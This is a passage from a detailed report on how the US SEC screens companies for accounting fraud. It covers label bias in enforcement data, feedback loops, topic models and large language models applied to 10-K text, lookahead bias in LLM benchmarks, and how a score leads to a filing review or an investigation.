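The AAER row matters most for the screens, and it is the least certain. It includes only 13 cases at former Andersen clients, and the difference between the groups narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level in the study's exact test. The authors also think 52 percent is too high, because the SEC had little to gain from cases involving an auditor that no longer existed. Their overall estimate has also changed. The 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* estimated that regulators and others caught a quarter of frauds and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

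Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, recruited nearly a thousand executives, asking some directly about their companies and giving others a list experiment. In a list experiment, half the participants see a few harmless statements, the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many are true. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which participants did. According to Herbold (2025), in *Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation*, no executive admitted to accounting fraud when asked directly, while the list experiment implied a rate of 12.4 percent. That figure covers about five years, so it is not directly comparable with the 10 percent a year from the Andersen study. Because the list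 experiment hides individual answers to the sensitive statement, researchers also can't use it to label individual companies.

Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, instead fit an economic model of managers' decisions to data on US companies. They estimate that a misreporting company has a 2.1 percent chance of being caught each year. At that rate, only about 8 percent of four-year frauds would be caught while under way, compared with Dyck and colleagues' estimate of one-third. The two studies define misreporting differently, but the size of the gap shows how much the estimates depend on the method.

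The number of frauds is also a poor measure of the harm they do. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest 20 percent of detected misstatements account for 92 percent of the total amount misstated. If big misstatements are easier to catch, a screen could miss most frauds and still catch most of the misstated amount.

### Labels follow enforcement policy

Enron is perhaps the best-known accounting fraud of this century, yet Gow points out that no AAER is directed at the company itself, and suggests this may be because Enron went bankrupt soon after the fraud came out. The SEC did issue releases about others involved. Its list of Enron cases includes one about the bank Merrill Lynch, and *Jeffrey K. Skilling et al.* (2015) announced the end of the SEC's civil case against Enron's former chief executive. In the dataset that Bao and colleagues assembled, the only release connected with Enron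 concerns Citigroup, which helped Enron report borrowed money as cash from its operations. A researcher who counted only releases against the company itself would label Enron's accounts as clean.

The SEC lacks the budget to pursue every fraud, and its priorities change. From 2001 to 2014, it issued an average of 54 AAERs a year, while shareholders filed about 220 securities class actions a year. Bao and colleagues ended their test period in 2008 because regulators cut back enforcement of accounting fraud from about 2009, which made it more likely that later frauds had gone undetected. Gow concluded that the model is useful only for predicting AAERs before 2009, and that no practitioner would want it. Gow may be overstating the problem, because the patterns the model learned could still hold in later years, but researchers would have no reliable way to check.

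If the SEC brought half as many cases while the amount of fraud stayed the same, the perfect screen's measured precision would fall from 33 to 17 percent, even though it flagged exactly the right companies. The drop in SEC cases in 2025 will create the same problem for anyone who tests a model on recent accounts.

### When a screen directs the search for new cases

The labels become even less reliable if a regulator uses a screen to decide where to look and then trains the next version on what its staff find. Bauguess described the main parts of this process in 2017. The SEC's program for investment advisers learned from the outcomes of past examinations, and its scores were becoming more important in deciding which advisers to examine next.

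Consider 1,000 manufacturers and 1,000 retailers, with 30 misstating companies in each group. Staff can examine 200 companies a year, and they find every fraud at the companies they examine. Out of habit, they have been examining twice as many manufacturers as retailers:

| | Manufacturers examined | Frauds found | Retailers examined | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, by habit | 133 | 4 | 67 | 2 |
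| Year 2, in proportion to past cases | 133 | 4 | 67 | 2 |
| Year 2, only the group with more past cases | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If staff divide their time in proportion to past cases, the imbalance continues indefinitely, even though manufacturers are no more likely than retailers to misstate their accounts. If staff examine only the group with more cases, the new data contain no retail fraud, and the next model will be even less likely to flag retailers. The screen would also appear to work, because staff would keep finding fraud among the companies it flags.

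This loop is probably weaker for company accounts than for investment advisers. Whistleblowers, auditors and journalists expose frauds without consulting the SEC's scores, and those cases also become labels. How much they weaken the loop is uncertain. Correia, Laporte and McNichols (2025), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, say there is little evidence on who detects the misstatements behind major restatements. The loop could hardly have affected which frauds came to light before the AQM existed, but investigators' habits about where to look could have biased those earlier labels in the same way.

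### Better labels and their limits

Researchers can take the SEC's choices out of the labels by using restatements, as Bertomeu and colleagues did. But a restatement usually requires a company to admit that its accounts were wrong. In *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019) used backdated stock options to test how often companies do this. A company that backdates options pretends it granted them on an earlier day, when its share price was lower, and can overstate its profit by leaving out part of their cost. Researchers can detect many cases from public data. Of the companies with a 95 percent probability of having materially misstated earnings, only 11.5 percent later restated. Even at 99 percent probability, only 16.1 percent did.

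The companies that restated were also larger, had more independent boards and were more likely to have a chief financial officer who had not been involved in the backdating. A model trained on restatements may therefore learn which companies are likely to admit misconduct.

Another approach is to estimate the chances of commission and detection separately. Barton and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, use a bivariate probit with partial observability. Leaving out a term that allows the two chances to be related, it says:

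P(recorded) = Φ(x·β) × Φ(z·γ)

Here x contains factors that affect whether a company misstates its accounts, such as pressure to meet a profit target, and z contains factors that affect whether anyone finds out. The model estimates the weights β and γ, and Φ turns each weighted sum into a probability. The conference paper *Detection-Controlled Prediction of Accounting Irregularities* applies the method to channel stuffing, in which a company ships its distributors more goods than they need so that it can record the sales early.

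A recorded rate of 1 percent could mean that 10 percent of companies misstate and a tenth of those get caught, or that 2 percent misstate and half get caught. To tell these apart, researchers need a factor that affects whether a misstatement is caught but not whether it is made. Such factors are scarce because managers who expect to be caught are less likely to cheat. A surprise as large as Andersen's collapse qualifies, but those are rare. Without a suitable factor, the answer depends heavily on the equations the researcher chose.

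Positive-unlabeled learning treats companies without an AAER as unknown instead of clean. In its simplest form, every fraud has the same chance, c, of entering the record, so:

P(committed) = P(recorded) / c

If c, the share of misstatements that lead to a recorded case, is one-third, a company with a 2 percent chance of a recorded case has a 6 percent chance of having misstated. Dividing by c gives a better estimate of how much fraud there is, but it triples every company's probability and leaves the ranking unchanged, so staff would examine the same companies as before. The ranking can change only if c differs between companies, and estimating those differences again requires separating the chance that a company misstates from the chance that it is caught.

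Random audits avoid this problem by giving every company the same chance of being examined. Tax authorities already use them. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns through its National Research Program and uses the results to update the scores that help select other returns for audit.

If the SEC examined 500 random companies in depth and 3 percent had misstated their accounts, it would expect to find about 15 cases. That is too few to train a flexible model, and the 95 percent margin of error on the overall rate would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. But the sample could still show that the screen misses many cases. If 8 of the 15 were in the bottom half of the screen's ranking, the screen would be doing no better than chance at finding them.

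Low-scoring companies already get reviewed under the SEC's three-year rule, but reviewers work from the companies' filings. To uncover an invented sale, an examiner may need invoices, bank records and confirmation from the customer, so a random audit would cost far more than a review. Even random audits would miss some frauds, so the fraud rate they produced would be a minimum.

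## Does reading the text of filings improve detection?

A screen that searches for unusual numbers can miss companies that misstate their accounts, because managers often choose false figures that look normal beside competitors' results or the company's own past results. But managers also explain the figures in the text of the annual report, and they may find it harder to explain where sales came from if those sales never happened. Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020), in *What Are You Saying?*, add that managers have more freedom in the text, because regulators struggle to police which subjects a company discusses and at what length.

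Most studies focus on Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the section of the 10-K where managers give their account of the year. It has no standard structure and averages about 8,300 words in the dataset from Amin and Aßenmacher's *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?* (2025). Lawyers help write these reports, so some of the wording is boilerplate that reveals little about any one company. The prose may also be complicated just because the business is.

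### Counting words

The simplest method is to count words from a list, but general-purpose lists work badly on company reports. For example, "liability" sounds negative in everyday English, but on a balance sheet it only means something the company owes. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list for financial text in 2011, and the SEC has used the same approach to measure how negative a filing is.

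Studies conflict on which tone signals misreporting. In the research that Brown and colleagues review, negative and uncertain language in 10-Ks is associated with accounting lawsuits, but companies sued for misreporting had used more optimistic language in their earnings announcements. *Artificial intelligence in fraud detection textual analysis of 10-K filings* (2025) also reports more positive words in fraudulent filings. Brown and colleagues themselves found almost no difference in negative words, which made up 1.29 percent of the text in filings covered by an AAER and 1.26 percent in other filings, a gap of 15 words in a 50,000-word report.

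Word counts also require someone to know which words matter. Bauguess described an early SEC experiment that searched old filings for mentions of credit default swaps, the contracts that spread losses through the banking system in 2008. Three banks mentioned them in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came in 2009, after the crisis had begun. Even an earlier increase would have helped only if staff had thought to search for the term. Because of this limitation, the SEC tried topic models, which don't need a list of search terms.

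### How a topic model finds themes

The usual topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats each filing as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different frequencies. The chance that a word picked from filing d is the word w is then:

P(w in d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) × φ(k,w)

Here θ(d,k) is the share of the filing that belongs to topic k, and φ(k,w) is the share of topic k's words that are w. At the start, the algorithm has only the words in each filing and must estimate both sets of shares. One common procedure is:

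1. Choose the number of topics and assign every word in every filing to one of them at random.
2. Take a single word. For each topic, multiply the share of the filing's other words that are in that topic by the share of the topic's words, across all filings, that are this word.
3. Reassign the word at random, with chances proportional to those products.
4. Do the same for every other word, and go through the whole collection many times.

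Suppose the algorithm has reached the word "covenant", a lender's condition on a loan. With invented numbers, and leaving out the small constants that prevent any chance from being exactly zero, step 2 gives:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the filing's other words | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the topic's words that are "covenant" | 0.1% | 2% |
| Product | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Chance of assignment | 10% | 90% |

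The algorithm will probably assign "covenant" to topic 2, even though most of the filing is about topic 1. It then becomes slightly more likely to assign "lender" and "default" to topic 2 when they appear in the same filing, and after many passes these words collect in one topic. A researcher who sees them at the top of the topic's word list can label it "credit agreements". The algorithm works without the label, and its useful output is the percentage of each filing that belongs to each topic.

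### What companies discuss when they misreport

In *Do fraudulent firms produce abnormal disclosure?*, Hoberg and Lewis (2017) applied LDA to MD&A sections. Lewis is the former SEC chief economist who introduced the AQM. They compared companies in AAERs with others of similar industry, size and age, and with the same companies in years without fraud. The second comparison matters because a company may always have written unusually.

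In the fraud years, managers gave fewer details about what drove the company's performance and wrote more about its positive aspects. They also wrote less about cash shortages and their own part in the company's strategy. Hoberg and Lewis found that the abnormal text predicted fraud in data they had not used to fit the model. These are average tendencies among companies that the SEC caught, and an honest manager may also be vague about a good year.

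Brown and colleagues tested whether the topics discussed in a filing could be used to screen for misreporting. They used the full text of 131,528 10-Ks from 1994 to 2012 and fitted a new topic model to every five-year window, because the subjects that companies write about change. For each window, they used logistic regression to estimate which topics were associated with misreporting, then scored the following year's filings. They compared topics with the financial variables of an expanded F-score and with 20 measures of style, such as sentence length and the number of exclamation marks.

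They also used three records of misreporting: AAERs, restatements that involved fraud or an investigation, and amended 10-Ks whose text pointed to the same things. These are the AUCs:

| Inputs | AAERs, 1999–2010 | Restatements, 2005–2012 | Amended 10-Ks, 1999–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial variables | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.589 |
| Style | 0.649 | 0.581 | 0.663 |
| Topics | 0.680 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
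| Financial variables and style | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| All three | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.670 |

Topics alone did about as well as financial variables on AAERs, and the combination did better than either. Adding topics to the other two sets produced a statistically significant gain for AAERs and restatements but not for amended 10-Ks.

The study's best-known figure is a 59 percent improvement in detecting AAER cases among the top 5 percent of scores. That figure is based on average yearly detection rates, 22.4 percent with topics and 14.1 percent without, so years with few cases count as much as years with many. Over the whole period, adding topics raised the number of cases caught from 70 to 96 out of 419, an increase of 37 percent. The top 5 percent contained roughly 1,490 filings, so the share of them that were AAER cases rose from about 4.7 to 6.4 percent.

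Part of that gain may come from hindsight. The AAER data had no release dates, so the test treats every case in the training years as already known. For restatements and amended 10-Ks, the researchers counted a case only once it had come to light. They also repeated all three tests without companies that had misreported in the training years, in case the model was recognizing familiar companies. The table gives the number of cases in the top 5 percent:

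| Record | All companies: financial variables and style | All companies: topics added | New cases only: financial variables and style | New cases only: topics added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAERs | 70 | 96 | 26 | 24 |
| Restatements | 17 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Amended 10-Ks | 98 | 105 | 74 | 79 |

Among companies with no misreporting in the training years, topics added almost nothing at this cutoff. Brown and colleagues still concluded that topics help, citing the rise in the AAER count from 23 to 26 when topics were added to financial variables alone. This restricted sample had only 134 AAER cases, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Even so, the 59 percent is a poor guide to how many new offenders a regulator would find.

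Enron shows why a topic score is hard to turn into a rule for examiners. The combined model ranked the company's 1999 filing above 93 percent of that year's filings, partly because Enron wrote far more than its peers about rising income. The next year's filing ranked above 98.5 percent, and the same topic contributed most to the score, but this time Enron had written less about it than almost all its peers. A model that researchers retrain every year can adapt to such a change, but an examiner who had learned to look for unusually long discussions of rising income would have been misled.

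### The SEC's model for investment advisers

The SEC has combined topics and tone in a model for investment advisers, the firms that people pay to manage their money or recommend investments. Bauguess described its two stages in 2017. In the first, algorithms that need no labels find the topics in each adviser's regulatory filings, measure how negative the filings are and pick out advisers whose reporting is unusual. The second stage adds the results of past examinations and trains a model to predict which advisers present a particular risk.

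Separating the stages makes good use of scarce labels. The first stage can learn from every filing, including those of advisers that nobody has examined. The second only has to learn which kinds of unusual filing have led to trouble. An adviser might stand out because its strategy is uncommon but lawful. If examiners have repeatedly found nothing wrong at such firms, the second stage can learn to give them low scores.

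In tests on past data, this model was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement, a lower standard than proven fraud. Bauguess acknowledged that it also raised false alarms and that high scores often had innocent explanations.

The figure is about advisers and can't be applied to company accounts. SEC examiners inspect advisers, so the model can learn from firms they examined and found to be in order. But the SEC has never inspected the books of most companies that have no AAER. Hoberg and Lewis studied company accounts in a separate research project at the agency.

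### Models that take account of context

LDA ignores the order of words. It represents "Profit rose because of new customers, not one-off gains" and "profit rose because of one-off gains, not new customers" identically, although only the first describes growth that is likely to last. A contextual language model such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, can distinguish them because it represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. BERT learned to do this by predicting words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. Researchers can then train it further on filings labeled as fraudulent or clean.

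Indranil Bhattacharya and Ana Mickovic did this with MD&A sections in 2024. Amsterdam Business School's *Can Context in Financial Reports Help Detect Fraud* reports that their model found five times as many fraudulent filings as standard text methods and three times as many as financial ratios, when each method selected the same number of filings to investigate. These gains are much larger than any in the topic study, but a large multiple can mean few additional cases if the older methods catch only a handful.

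Amin and Aßenmacher got a far less encouraging result. They trained models on filings up to 2008 and tested them on filings from 2011, leaving a gap because frauds take years to come out. *Financial misstatement detection* (2023) argues that test designs without this kind of realism give no reasonable estimate of how a model would perform in practice. Amin and Aßenmacher gave several kinds of input to two tree-based classifiers, with these AUCs:

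| Input | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting numbers | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 29 LDA topics | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ModernBERT | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Sentence embeddings, which represent whole sentences as lists of numbers, and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, both did slightly worse than topics. All the text models did worse than the model that used financial figures. The comparison favored that model, which learned from 1,700 fraud cases, while most of the text models learned from 937. The text test also included only 64 frauds. Unlike Bhattacharya and Mickovic, Amin and Aßenmacher used the language model's general representation of the text without first training the model to recognize fraud, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies.

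They also tested text only by itself, so text might still improve detection when combined with financial figures. *Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* (2025) combines the two in a model called DeepFraud, which tracks how a company's paragraphs, word frequencies and financial ratios change over time. On reports from 1995 to 2024, DeepFraud did better on average than the methods it was compared with.

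### Asking a large language model to judge

A large language model can read a report and give an opinion without any training on fraud cases. Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *EDINET-Bench*, tested this on Japanese annual reports. They identified fraud from the reasons that companies gave when they corrected a report. Each model read 224 reports, 122 of them fraudulent, and estimated the probability of fraud. The researchers gave it the financial statements in one run and added the text in another:

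| Model | AUC, statements | AUC, statements and text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Random forest, trained on 865 other reports | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Adding text helped most of the language models, but none beat a random forest that used only numbers. In their explanations, some models treated a report as safer because a well-known firm had audited it, which is a weak reason, since Arthur Andersen was well known when it audited Enron. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

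Reading a report with Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about ten seconds and cost about 10 cents. At that price, running a model on one report from each of the 7,400 companies in the SEC's review programme would cost about $740, though longer reports would cost more. Checking the results would cost more than running the model. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026), three consultants warn that error rates are still high and that the SEC would have to validate a model's output before acting on it.

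In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (June 2026) gave eight models a harder test. They took 294 misleading passages, mostly from MD&A sections, from the reports of companies that the SEC later acted against, and asked the models whether each passage was misleading. GPT-5.5 recognized 12 (4 percent), and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, recognized 72 (24 percent).

The models did much better when they could compare the text with figures. In 34 cases, Liu and colleagues gave them management's explanation of the results together with the original and corrected figures. GPT-5.5 and four other models judged every explanation misleading, and the remaining three missed one each. This suggests that explanations written to sound plausible often succeed, and that a reader needs outside evidence to recognize them as misleading. But a regulator screening new filings does not have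 the corrected figures.

Neither test included an honest passage or explanation, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100 percent on both. Even GPT-5.5's score of 4 percent could be useful to a regulator if the model flagged almost no honest passages, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it flags them.

*AuditAgent* (2025) gives the models more evidence by having several of them search across a company's reports. In a test whose answers came from cases brought by the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the system found substantially more of the relevant evidence than general-purpose agents did. This task is closer to investigating a company than to ranking thousands of them.

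### Detection or memory?

Large language models may flag a filing because their training data covered the later scandal, a problem that word lists and LDA do not have. Brown and colleagues trained their topic model only on filings from the preceding five years, so it had no information about how Enron ended. A modern language model has probably been trained on news stories, court papers and books about Enron. If it flags Enron's 1999 report as suspicious, that material may be the reason.

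*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) shows how strong such memories can be. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price would rise or fall. The company had been in the news because of a sudden jump in its share price. With no other information, the model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99 percent. *Caution Ahead* (2025) concludes that this kind of bias may explain much of commercial models' apparent ability to predict financial outcomes.

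The same check would work for fraud. A researcher could give the model only a company's name and a fiscal year and ask whether the accounts were false. If the model did as well as it did with the whole report, the report would have contributed nothing to the score.

Another safeguard is to hide the company's identity. *EDINET-Bench* does this by using financial statements without company names or exact years. When Sugiura and colleagues asked seven models to name the company from the statements, none was right more than 5 percent of the time, so memory probably contributed little to the scores based on statements alone. Those scores were modest, at 0.63 or below for the major models. They rose when the researchers added the text, which includes passages that can identify the company, such as its history. The increase of 0.10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore come from better evidence,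 from recognizing the company, or from both.

Sugiura and colleagues also compared results by year. A model that relied on memory should do worse on recent reports, which it is less likely to have read about, but they found no such decline. This is some evidence that the text helped, although 224 reports over about ten years leave only about 20 a year to compare. The *AuditFraudBench* results also suggest that models weren't relying on memory. Its passages come from companies with published enforcement cases, and models that were recalling those cases would hardly have missed so many.

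Hiding names can remove useful information too. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) considers a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. A reader who knows the company can tell whether that is a small part of its staff or most of it, but a reader of the masked text may not be able to. A lower score after masking could therefore mean that the model had been relying on memory or that it had lost context it needed. Masking could also improve a score. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a "distraction effect", in which what a model has learned about a famous company can interfere with its reading of the text. A model may also recognize a distinctive business without its name.

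Testing a model only on documents written after its training data ends avoids these problems. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) took this approach with more than 900 financial documents from 2025. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, struggled to find errors, particularly in complicated cases. However, this task differs from detecting fraud because an error can be visible in the text, while an invented sale is not.

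For fraud, this kind of test takes years. If a model's training data end in December 2025, the first safe annual reports are those for fiscal 2025, and the SEC's releases about them would appear around 2029, given the usual four-year delay. Researchers could get an answer sooner by using older reports whose misstatements became public only after the training data ended. The training data might include those reports but could not include the later disclosure of the fraud. Researchers would have few such cases, however, because the SEC brought fewer actions in 2025.

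## How does a score lead to a review or an investigation?

A high score has no legal effect of its own. It can lead to a case only if someone at the SEC decides to look at the company more closely and investigators then find evidence that would hold up in court. The SEC doesn't tell companies their scores, so a company that receives questions usually can't know whether a model prompted them. The main stages are:

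| Stage | Who does the work | What they can ask for | Known use of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing review | Accountants and lawyers in the Division of Corporation Finance | Written explanations and clearer disclosure | The SEC first intended the AQM for these staff, but it keeps most of its criteria for choosing companies secret |
| Informal inquiry | Lawyers and accountants in the Division of Enforcement | Documents and interviews that the company provides voluntarily | By 2016 SEC staff could compare companies on CIRA's dashboards |
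| Formal investigation | The same division, with the power to issue subpoenas | Documents and sworn testimony that the company must provide | Staff could use the measures behind a score to decide what to request |
| Case | The commissioners vote to bring it, and a judge decides it unless the company settles | Penalties, repayment of profits and bans on executives | An SEC official said in 2017 that a prediction cannot be the only basis |

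An investigation can also begin without a filing review, for instance when an employee reports a fraud.

### The filing review

The invented toolmaker whose accruals stood out in the Jones regression had just changed auditors, and its customers owed it $60 million more than a year earlier. A reviewer in Corporation Finance who saw this might open its annual report. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the division's accountants also check any reports the company has filed since. They then consider whether more information would be material to understanding the company and to an investor's decision. If so, they send a comment letter.

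In the letter, the staff might ask why customers' unpaid bills grew by $60 million when sales grew by only $100 million. Management might answer that a large new retailer takes 90 days to pay, and the staff might ask the company to add a sentence about this to its next annual report. A company that had invented the retailer's orders could give the same answer, and a reviewer working only from filings would have trouble telling the difference. If the answer looks wrong, the reviewer can refer the company to Enforcement. The SEC publishes the letter and the reply on EDGAR after the review ends.

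In comment letters from fiscal 2023 and 2024, staff commented most often on management's discussion of results, profit measures that depart from standard accounting rules, and foreign ownership at companies based in China. Most comment letters have little to do with invented sales. The reviewers' main job is to improve disclosure, which is slightly different from the purpose of a screen that ranks companies by the chance of a misstatement.

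### How staff choose companies for review

The three-year rule limits how much a score can affect which companies staff review. With about 7,400 companies, the rule requires roughly 2,470 reviews a year, or 4,930 over two years. Staff completed 6,695 reviews in fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined, so about 1,760, or a quarter, went beyond the minimum. This is a rough estimate because the number of companies changes and an early review also counts towards the three-year requirement. A score could matter most for these extra reviews, which the SEC calls elective. It could also help staff decide how thoroughly to read a report they must review anyway.

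The inspector general's audit is the most detailed public evidence on how staff make these choices, and it gives little sign that they follow a common ranking. The auditors found that only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded the risk factors that led it to choose a company. The other eight did so occasionally or not at all. About 68 percent of the staff who answered the auditors' survey knew why they had chosen companies for elective review. Nearly 30 percent said that nobody documented the decisions or that they did not know whether anyone did.

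The division drafted guidance on the law's six risk factors in May 2017, but eight years later it was still a draft and covered only one factor, the company's market value. It set no threshold for how much a share price must move to count as significantly volatile, so one office could treat a 30 percent fall as a warning while another ignored it.

Staff often left no record of how they decided what to read once they had chosen a company. The auditors examined 43 annual-report reviews and found that staff had documented the scope of only about 40 percent. The sample was small and not random, so the percentage may not hold for all 6,695 reviews. The division's managers replied that their office heads have long experience of weighing risks. That may be true, but without records nobody can check whether relying on their judgment uncovers more problems than using a model would, or whether staff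 who had a model's scores considered them.

The published audit mentions neither the AQM nor CIRA. The division keeps its criteria confidential to stop companies from working around them, so the omission doesn't prove that reviewers ignore these tools. But when the survey asked employees what the SEC could automate, some proposed gathering and presenting data such as financial ratios. CIRA had offered dozens of ratios on a dashboard since at least 2015, which suggests that these employees weren't using it or that it didn't give them what they needed.

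In December 2022, a contractor recommended that the division use machine learning to assign filings to staff, screen repeat registration statements and document reviews. None of these tasks involves ranking companies by their risk of misstatement. Many of the recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025. Only 24 of the 109 employees who answered the survey thought the SEC could automate even part of the process, and staff were clear that software should not replace professional judgment.

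The division accepted the auditors' recommendations. It promised to settle its interpretation of the law by November 2025 and to require written reasons for elective reviews by February 2026. If staff now record those reasons, a later audit could compare reviews prompted by a model's warning to those that began in other ways.

In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that Corporation Finance had no documented controls for supervisors to verify how staff conducted filing reviews. Supervisors relied on unwritten procedures instead. Yet the SEC had told Congress in each of its 14 annual reports on the subject that its supervisory controls were effective.

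Enforcement had 25 written controls, and its evaluators had found all of them effective in fiscal 2024. But GAO found that 11 had no specific, measurable standard for judging whether they had worked. The SEC agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations. Neither audit tested how well the SEC identifies companies that make misstatements. Staff could make good choices while keeping poor records, but without the records the SEC would find it hard to learn whether its screens help.

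### Tips, restatements and press reports

One of those 11 controls covers tips. According to Bloomberg Government, the SEC receives more than 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year, ranging from detailed whistleblower reports to vague grievances. Every week, Enforcement lists those that have waited too long and emails the groups responsible if they have not recorded a reason for the delay. GAO objected that the people testing this procedure had no definition of a failure. Neither audit describes a similar procedure for companies with high scores.

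Staff who are interested in a company can search the SEC's records for earlier tips about it. This can turn a weak warning into a strong one. Return to the example of 1,000 companies, seven of which have misstated their accounts, and a screen that flags four of the seven and 46 of the others. Suppose the SEC has also received detailed tips about three of the seven and five of the others:

| | Misstating companies | Other companies | Share that misstated |
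|---|---|---|---|
| The screen flags the company | 4 | 46 | 8% |
| The SEC has a detailed tip | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Both | 1.7 | 0.2 | 88% |

The last row shows averages and assumes that flagged companies are as likely to draw a tip as unflagged ones, both among misstating companies and among the others. Of the three tips about misstating companies, four-sevenths, or 1.7, would then be about flagged ones. The two signals would actually overlap more, because a sudden fall in profit may both raise a company's score and anger its employees. The 88 percent is therefore optimistic, but the combination would still be stronger than either signal alone. It would also miss most of the seven misstating companies, so staff should use it to decide which companies to look at first, not as a condition for looking at a company at all.

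A tip can also provide details that a score lacks. The score shows only that the toolmaker's accruals are unusual for its industry, while a sales manager who reports that the company shipped empty boxes in December has named a transaction, a date and at least one witness. To encourage such reports, Congress in 2010 required the SEC to pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties in large, successful cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, puts the awards for fiscal 2026 at more than $158 million, divided among 65 people.

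A material restatement is the first factor on the statute's list. The company has already admitted that its figures were wrong, so investigators only have to find out who knew and when. Staff can also get names and documents to look for from a newspaper investigation or a short seller's report.

In 2010 Dyck, Morse and Zingales published a study of who exposed the frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited the SEC with about 7 percent of the discoveries, employees with about 17 percent and the media with about 13 percent. The study shows how much of the SEC's work began with other people's discoveries, but it can't show what screens have changed because the period it covers ended years before the AQM. A screen would be most valuable at companies where nobody has come forward, but investigators also have the least to start from there.

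### From inquiry to case

Enforcement staff usually begin with a preliminary inquiry to decide whether the matter deserves a full investigation. They may call the toolmaker's lawyers and ask for the retailer's contract, the shipping records and proof of payment. The company can refuse, but most companies cooperate. These documents can resolve questions that the filing review left open. If they show that the retailer received the goods in December and paid for them in March, the staff can close the matter, and the public may never hear of it.

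Staff need a formal order of investigation before they can issue subpoenas to compel answers. In March 2025 the commissioners took back the power to approve these orders, which they had delegated to the enforcement director in 2009. Investigators now have to persuade the commissioners before issuing subpoenas as well as at the end of the investigation. An unusual score alone would be a weak argument for an order, but staff would have a good argument if they also had an invoice that the customer didn't recognize.

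If the evidence supports charges, staff normally use a Wells notice to tell the company or executive that they intend to recommend them and to invite a written reply. The SEC recently updated its Enforcement Manual to standardize this step and explain how it rewards cooperation, according to WilmerHale. The commissioners then vote on whether to bring the case, and an AAER can follow only if they approve it.

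Bauguess was referring to this last step when he said in 2017 that a prediction cannot be the sole basis of an action. He also said that people had to take part at every stage of the SEC's risk assessment and that an algorithm could not prepare a referral to Enforcement. He began with the usual notice that the views were his own, so his statement is good evidence of how a senior official saw the agency's practice, but not a rule that the commissioners adopted. The same is true of the earlier assurance that anomalies alone would not lead to an informal inquiry.

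The SEC would find it very hard to win a case with a score alone. In a civil case, it must show that its allegations are more likely true than not, but more than 90 percent of the companies that the corrected RUSBoost model flagged had not misstated their accounts, even assuming that regulators miss two-thirds of frauds. The SEC must also identify the false statement and, for most kinds of fraud, show that someone made it knowingly or recklessly, and a model trained on balance sheets has no information about what an executive knew.

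Bauguess's principle still leaves scores with a lot of influence. If a screen suggested all twenty inquiries that staff open, each case that follows will rest on documents and witnesses, but the screen will have determined which companies were at risk of being caught. Evidence gathered later protects companies that the screen wrongly flags, but a company with a low score would face no questions, even if it had committed the same misconduct as those caught.

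Outsiders can see little of this process because most investigations are confidential. For *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2021), Terrence Blackburne and three colleagues obtained records of all the investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. Companies had initially disclosed only 19 percent of them. Researchers can use such records to see which companies the SEC investigated, including those that never faced charges. To find out whether scores influenced which companies the SEC chose, they would also need each company's score at the time, which the SEC doesn't release.

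Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal reported in 2011 that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, perhaps because nearby cases are more convenient for an agency with a tight budget. A screen could reduce that bias by scoring all companies with the same formula, wherever they are. But if its training labels come from past cases, it may still flag more of the kinds of company that are common near SEC offices.

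### The SEC's AI organisation in late 2026

The SEC has reorganized its work on AI several times since the summer of 2025. In August 2025, it created a task force to coordinate AI projects across the agency, remove obstacles to them and oversee their governance. The SEC now calls this the SI Task Force, for "super intelligence", on a web page updated in October 2026. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

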